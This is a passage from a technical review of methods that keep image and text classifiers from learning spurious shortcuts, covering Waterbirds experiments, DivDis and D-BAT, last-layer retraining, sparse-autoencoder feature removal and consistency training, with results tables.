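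A second test added random noise to the background. With the weakest noise, worst-label accuracy was 43.5% for ERM and 67.2% for gradient search combined with a gradient penalty. With the strongest noise, it fell to 22.0% and 50.8%. The combined method is clearly more robust, but its 16-point drop shows that it did not ignore the background. Swapping backgrounds between healthy and infected leaves would be a better test, and the existing masks make this possible.

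### Waterbirds without counterexamples

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduces Waterbirds-100%, a version of Waterbirds whose training photographs are perfectly confounded by design. The training set has 3,694 landbirds on land, 1,101 waterbirds on water and no other combinations. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water.

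Their method replaces hand-drawn masks with a description of the task. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web:

1. CLIP compares each training image with the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
2. Grad-CAM finds the parts of the image that contributed to the match. This gives a coarse map *A*, with values near 1 where CLIP detects a bird and near 0 elsewhere.
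3. The classifier trains with a gradient penalty that is strongest where *A* is low.

For *m* images, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big\| (1 - A_i) \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \Big\|_1$$

The developer needs to say only that the task is about birds, without knowing that the background is a shortcut. Petryk and colleagues report worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background, averaged over ten runs:

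| Method | Standard Waterbirds (5% counterexamples) | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| Class weighting | 73.7% | 34.8% |
| Learned attention, no description | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Language-guided attention | 76.5% | 56.7% |
| CLIP alone, no training on birds | 43.5% | 43.5% |

Without the 240 counterexamples, ordinary training does 39 points worse. Class weighting, which here is the same as group weighting, makes almost no difference. The description adds 22 points, but the network still misclassifies more than 40% of its worst group. CLIP sometimes fails to locate the bird, and the classifier then learns from an inaccurate map. Like any region mask, the map can't separate features that share pixels. Petryk and colleagues give a person's age and race as an example.

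#### The same images with a different task

The training labels fit "land or water background" as well as they fit "landbird or waterbird". Petryk and colleagues therefore kept the training images and labels, changed the description to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", and tested the networks on recognizing the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% with ordinary training to 80.2%. The description can lead the network to learn either feature, which is good evidence that it supplies information missing from the labels.

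The two ordinary-training baselines can't be the same networks, although they trained on the same data with the same settings. Bird and background conflict in half the test images, and on those images a network that is right about one is wrong about the other. A single network's average accuracies on the two tasks can therefore add up to at most 150%, but the reported averages, 69.8% and 86.8%, add up to 156.6%. One possible explanation for the difference is that Petryk and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose which version of each network to keep. Their validation images include counterexamples labeled for the task being tested, so even ordinary training may have benefited from information outside the training data.

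#### Bounding boxes and pairs of images

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, removed that source of help by making the validation set perfectly confounded too. They used bounding boxes, which are cheaper to draw than exact masks. Their loss rewards the network for having a large share of its positive attribution (the evidence for its prediction) inside the box:

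$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p} M_p A^+_p}{\sum_{p} A^+_p}$$

Here *M*<sub>p</sub> is 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and *A*<sup>+</sup><sub>p</sub> is the positive attribution at pixel *p*. The network can use any part of the box, so it doesn't have to use the strips of background around the bird. In the comparison by Surner and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 41.0%, 47.0% or 56.1% with this approach, depending on the attribution method, and 37.9% with ordinary training.

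Surner and colleagues used pairs of images that show the same bird on different backgrounds. Each training step first updates the network to make its internal evidence for each class more similar within a pair, while keeping that evidence different for birds of different classes. It then makes an ordinary update on the labels. If the network's predictions disagree within too many pairs, the method shrinks the second update so that it can't undo the first.

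Worst-group accuracy was already 83.9% with 40 pairs. It reached 86.3% with 124 pairs (2.6% of the training set) and only 87.0% with 1,208. On the reversed task, the method scored 86.7%. Surner and colleagues report a 13.8-point lead over language guidance there, but the 72.9% they use for language guidance is Petryk and colleagues' result for ordinary training. Language guidance actually scored 80.2%, so the lead is 6.5 points.

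#### Swapping backgrounds with a few hundred masks

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used masks to create counterexamples for the whole training set. They marked the bird on a coarse grid in 287 images and trained a second network to find birds in the rest. They used a generator to fill the holes left by removing the birds, and pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training.

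They tested methods on standard Waterbirds with and without its two minority groups. The images therefore differ slightly from those in Waterbirds-100%, but the confounding is just as complete:

| Method | Worst group, all four groups in training | Worst group, two groups in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Filling in regions with exact masks for every image | 85.7% | 79.1% |
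| Background swapping | about 94% | about 92% |

This is a cleaner test of group DRO than the decoy digits, where the reported 64.1% may have been a copying error. Group DRO beats ERM by 7 points with counterexamples but does no better than ERM without them, as the theory predicts. Background swapping loses only about two points.

The masks don't have to be precise, but missing part of the bird does more harm than including some background. Accuracy fell only slightly when Roder and Schweighofer marked every grid cell that contained any part of the bird. It fell sharply when they marked only cells that the bird filled completely, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background and ended up in images with the wrong label. The filling method mattered little. Using the image's average color instead of the generator lowered accuracy by only about two points.

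On these birds, altered images worked much better than penalties on explanations. Penalties reached at most 56.7% accuracy on the worst group, while pairs and background swaps reached 86% to 92%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method used its masks, because the penalties relied on rough maps or boxes. A gradient penalty with exact bird masks might do better.

Waterbirds also favors background swapping because its test images are themselves made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. An animal pasted into an ordinary photograph may have the wrong lighting, scale or position, and a network could learn to recognize those flaws. Training on leaf photographs with swapped backgrounds, then testing on leaves photographed outside the laboratory, would show how much of the gain remains.

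## Approaches that use neither masks nor counterfactuals

A perfectly confounded dataset lacks only one piece of information, which feature matters, and marking or altering images one by one is a lot of work to supply it. If training produced several models that each relied on a different feature, a person could supply it by picking one of them, perhaps with the help of a single labeled photograph. A network may even have learned the core feature already but not use it enough.

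The best results support this view less than they appear to, because both methods used other outside information. One reached 82% worst-group accuracy on perfectly confounded bird photographs, using 16 extra labels and unlabeled photographs of the missing groups. The other reached 89% on perfectly confounded biographies with no extra labels, but it relied on a person's judgment of the model's internal features.

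### Searching for another explanation

Ross and colleagues proposed a search for cases where nobody has marked the irrelevant region. It uses their gradient penalty, but the masks come from the network's own gradients:

1. Train a network without masks.
2. Mark the input positions with the largest gradients, usually those at least two-thirds as large as the maximum. This tends to mark 2% to 5% of positions.
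3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked positions.
4. Add the new network's most important positions to the masks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

On the toy color images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, because the masks now covered both regions.

On decoy digits, where a gray patch reveals the label, a single repetition raised test accuracy to that of a network trained on ordinary digits. In later rounds the gradients followed the digits' strokes more closely, but by the last round some networks had begun to use the patch again. One possible reason is that the masks grow with every round, and once they cover much of the digit, the network goes back to using any patch pixels they missed.

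Someone therefore has to decide which network to keep, and training accuracy is a poor guide. On the combined iris and tumor data, the later networks had lower training accuracy than the first but higher test accuracy. Ross and colleagues leave the choice to an expert who compares the networks' explanations. The expert, like someone who draws masks, has to know that the patch is irrelevant, but can judge a handful of networks instead of marking thousands of images. Like hand-drawn masks, the search can't separate a digit's color from its shape.

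### Training models to disagree

In DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced, one network has several output layers, called heads. Every head learns to fit the labels, but the heads must also make independent predictions on a separate set of unlabeled images. With *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> for the prediction of head *i*, the loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

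The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the labeled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabeled images, which measures how much their predictions depend on each other. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix *p*(*y*). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabeled image the same label.

Suppose the unlabeled images contain all four Waterbirds groups in equal numbers. If both heads use the background, each prediction determines the other, and their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two classes. If one head uses the background and the other uses the bird, their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 0.69. Lee and colleagues ask for independence and not just disagreement because opposite answers can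 come from the same feature.

They tested DivDis on datasets from which they had deleted every counterexample. The table gives worst-group accuracy over the combinations of label and shortcut:

| Dataset: label, shortcut | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
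| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences, negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Comparing with ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds overstates the gain, because other studies of nearly the same data report 33% to 38%. An ensemble of two independently trained models is a better comparison, and it scored 34.8%. Choosing the better member with extra labels raised that only to 36.0%, since both members had learned much the same rule. Most of DivDis's advantage therefore comes from making the heads differ. Group DRO's 47.1% is also weak, since its average accuracy was 55.6% and random guessing would score 50% on both measures.

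DivDis did worse than ERM on wavy hair. ERM already averaged 87.0% there, so the shortcut may have done little harm, and training the heads to disagree may have reduced accuracy.

The unlabeled images provide information that the training data lacks. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used the validation images without their labels, and about half of those show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. If the unlabeled images came from the same source as the training data, none would show these combinations. A head that used the bird and one that used the background would then agree on every image, so the loss could not reward the difference between them.

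DivDis also needs enough heads. In one test, each image combined four smaller pictures, all of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% on the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, but only 53.4%, barely above chance, on the hardest, a small color photograph. A network trained to recognize only the photographs reached 68.7%.

Gains can be modest when the shortcut arose naturally. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. Its unlabeled set had equal numbers of images with and without drains, so someone had to know about the drains to assemble it.

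#### One model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains separate models in sequence. The first model, *h*<sub>1</sub>, trains normally. The second, *h*<sub>2</sub>, has to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled images *x̃*:

$$\min_{h_2}\; \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h_2(x),y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde x} -\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big)\Big)$$

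Here *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>(0)</sup> is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and the other terms follow the same notation. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models give different answers if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two binary features *c* and *s* both equal the label in training, the first model uses only *c*, and the unlabeled data contain only the combinations missing from training:

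| *c* | *s* | In the training data | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

The labels determine the second model's answers in the first two rows, and the disagreement term determines them in the other two, so the model's output equals *s* in every row.

DivDis would fail on these unlabeled data. In the last two rows, each model's answer determines the other's, so the mutual information is at its maximum and the loss penalizes the pair that the search should find. D-BAT has the opposite problem when the unlabeled data include familiar combinations, because it trains the models to disagree on those too, against the labels. A small α limits this problem, and Pagliardini and colleagues, whose values ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, preferred smaller ones when the unlabeled data resembled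 the training data.

They tested D-BAT on three perfectly confounded datasets. One has digits in a fixed color per class, and the other two place a digit above a picture of clothing or of a vehicle. In the last two columns, the unlabeled images come from classes that are not in the training data:

| Core feature | ERM | D-BAT, unlabeled test-like images | ERM, second setup | D-BAT, unlabeled images of other classes |
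|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape (shortcut: color) | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Clothing (shortcut: digit) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle (shortcut: digit) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

D-BAT's 90.1% accuracy is the best evidence here that a developer doesn't need counterexamples during training. Guessing among the five classes would score 20%. The models trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabeled images showed only the digits 5 to 9 in random colors, so no training image, labeled or unlabeled, showed a 3 in the wrong color. D-BAT also separated color from shape, which no region mask can do. But it still required unlabeled images in which color and shape vary independently.

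The vehicle result is much weaker. D-BAT gained only eight points with unlabeled images of frogs, cats and other subjects. Pagliardini and colleagues warn of a general weakness that could contribute. If the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can keep the old shortcut on familiar images and disagree with the first model only on unfamiliar ones. This happens more easily with large networks.

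### How many labels the choice takes

Once two models rely on different features, very few labels are enough to choose between them. A label helps only if the models disagree on the image. With two classes, exactly one of them is then right, so the label favors that model.

Lee and colleagues therefore request labels for the images with the greatest disagreement. They used 16 in most experiments. On digits paired with vehicle photographs, one label was enough to find the better head, while randomly chosen images took up to 32. They also derive a guarantee for random labels. To pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

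$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the two best heads. For two heads with accuracies of 90% and 50% and δ = 0.05, that comes to 55.

These labels are in effect counterexamples, since both heads fit the training data and the images on which they disagree most should come mainly from the missing groups. The method makes a few counterexamples more useful. On perfectly confounded Waterbirds and CelebA data, DivDis with four labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128, although DivDis also had the unlabeled images. Its 82.4% on Waterbirds is close to what Surner and colleagues reached with 40 pairs of images, and about ten points below the result for background swapping.

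Pagliardini and colleagues did not set such a small budget. They kept whichever of the two models scored higher on a labeled validation set in which the shortcut was random, so they used far more counterexamples than the selection probably needed.

A person can also choose between heads without any new labels by looking at their heatmaps. On the digit-and-vehicle pairs, one of Lee and colleagues' heads focused on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and a single training image was enough to tell them apart. By choosing a head, the person supplies the same knowledge a region mask would, but only once.

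### Retraining the last layer

Some networks don't need a second model because they have already learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of confounding. They then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain gray. These are the worst-group accuracies:

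| Training data | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples misclassifies most images in its worst group, yet it recognizes birds on a gray background almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". A gray background contributes little, so the network correctly predicts "waterbird".

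If a network's score is a weighted sum of features, correcting the network means changing the weights. Deep feature reweighting does this by retraining the last layer on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it matches or beats the leading methods, including group DRO, on standard benchmarks. Retraining the last layer is logistic regression on existing features, so it takes far fewer counterexamples than learning the features would.

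The networks in the table had also trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of birds, so some of their bird features came from there. To test feature learning without ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. Retraining on balanced data let them classify the lower picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a vehicle, where the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. When just 1% of the training images were counterexamples, retraining worked for vehicles too.

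A network can therefore learn the core feature from a perfectly confounded dataset, though not reliably. Half of the balanced set used to choose between features consists of counterexamples, and without any counterexamples, even good features don't help.

### Removing features from inside the network

A person could instead inspect the model's features and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Gender determined the profession in every training biography, so two of the four combinations of gender and profession had no examples.

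The classifier uses the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Single neurons in such models rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each **v**<sub>i</sub> is a direction, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of that feature in the current text, **b** is a constant and **ε** is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Their method, SHIFT, then has three steps:

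1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate the most influential features and judge whether each feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.

The person doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance, and no biography of a male nurse or female professor is necessary. Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced biographies, and also how often the prediction matched the person's gender instead of the profession:

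| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data ("oracle") | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns are enough to calculate accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar combinations of gender and profession. Gender points to the right profession in half the balanced biographies and to the wrong one in the other half. The original classifier must have been right on about 99% of the first half and 24% of the second. After removal and retraining, the figures are 95% and 91%, a loss of about four points on familiar combinations and a gain of about 67 on unfamiliar ones. The correction used no labels that distinguish gender from profession.

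This is the strongest result for the view that masks and counterfactuals are unnecessary, although the person's judgments do the same job as a mask, applied to internal features instead of input positions. The method is more flexible than a region mask because it can separate two features that share the same words or pixels. But it requires a model that represents gender and profession separately. Pythia presumably learned to do this from general text where the two vary independently. A network trained only on the confounded biographies might have one feature for both.

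The dictionary also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and inspecting its features would not reveal a shortcut hidden there. Removing neurons instead of dictionary features raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) works on the problem of missed features with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts, and maps the features behind a biography classifier built on the same language model.

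### Consistency training

Consistency training uses a language model's own outputs to correct it, mostly without human labels. It rewards the model for giving similar outputs across samples, prompts or answer formats. This could weaken the shortcut if the shortcut made the model's answers unstable.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the idea on restaurant reviews. They kept only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't, so whether a review mentioned ambiance predicted its sentiment in every training example. They fine-tuned language models on these reviews and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the shortcut on an average of 40.3% of them.

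Consistency training had no systematic effect. Reliance on the shortcut fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half. Five of the methods train the model on new answers it generates, such as the one it is most confident about. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods changed reliance on the shortcut by between −3.9 and +2.5 percentage points on average. This would be expected if the answers carry no new information about the task, since a model that treats "ambiance" as praise can do so consistently.

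The other two methods train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. Such pairs resemble counterfactual examples, but the target comes from the model rather than from someone who knows the right answer. One method reduced reliance on the shortcut by 13.2 points on average and the other increased it by 9.5, but with 20 runs each, neither change was statistically significant.

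The largest models, with 70 billion parameters, were the exception. Their reliance fell in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. Africa and Mani call their results at this scale exploratory. They used one random seed for each of two models, so the ten runs probably share two starting points. If the effect is real, it most likely comes from what the models learned about sentiment before fine-tuning. A large model has been trained on many reviews that praise the food without mentioning the room, and its own answers could bring back some of what it learned from them.
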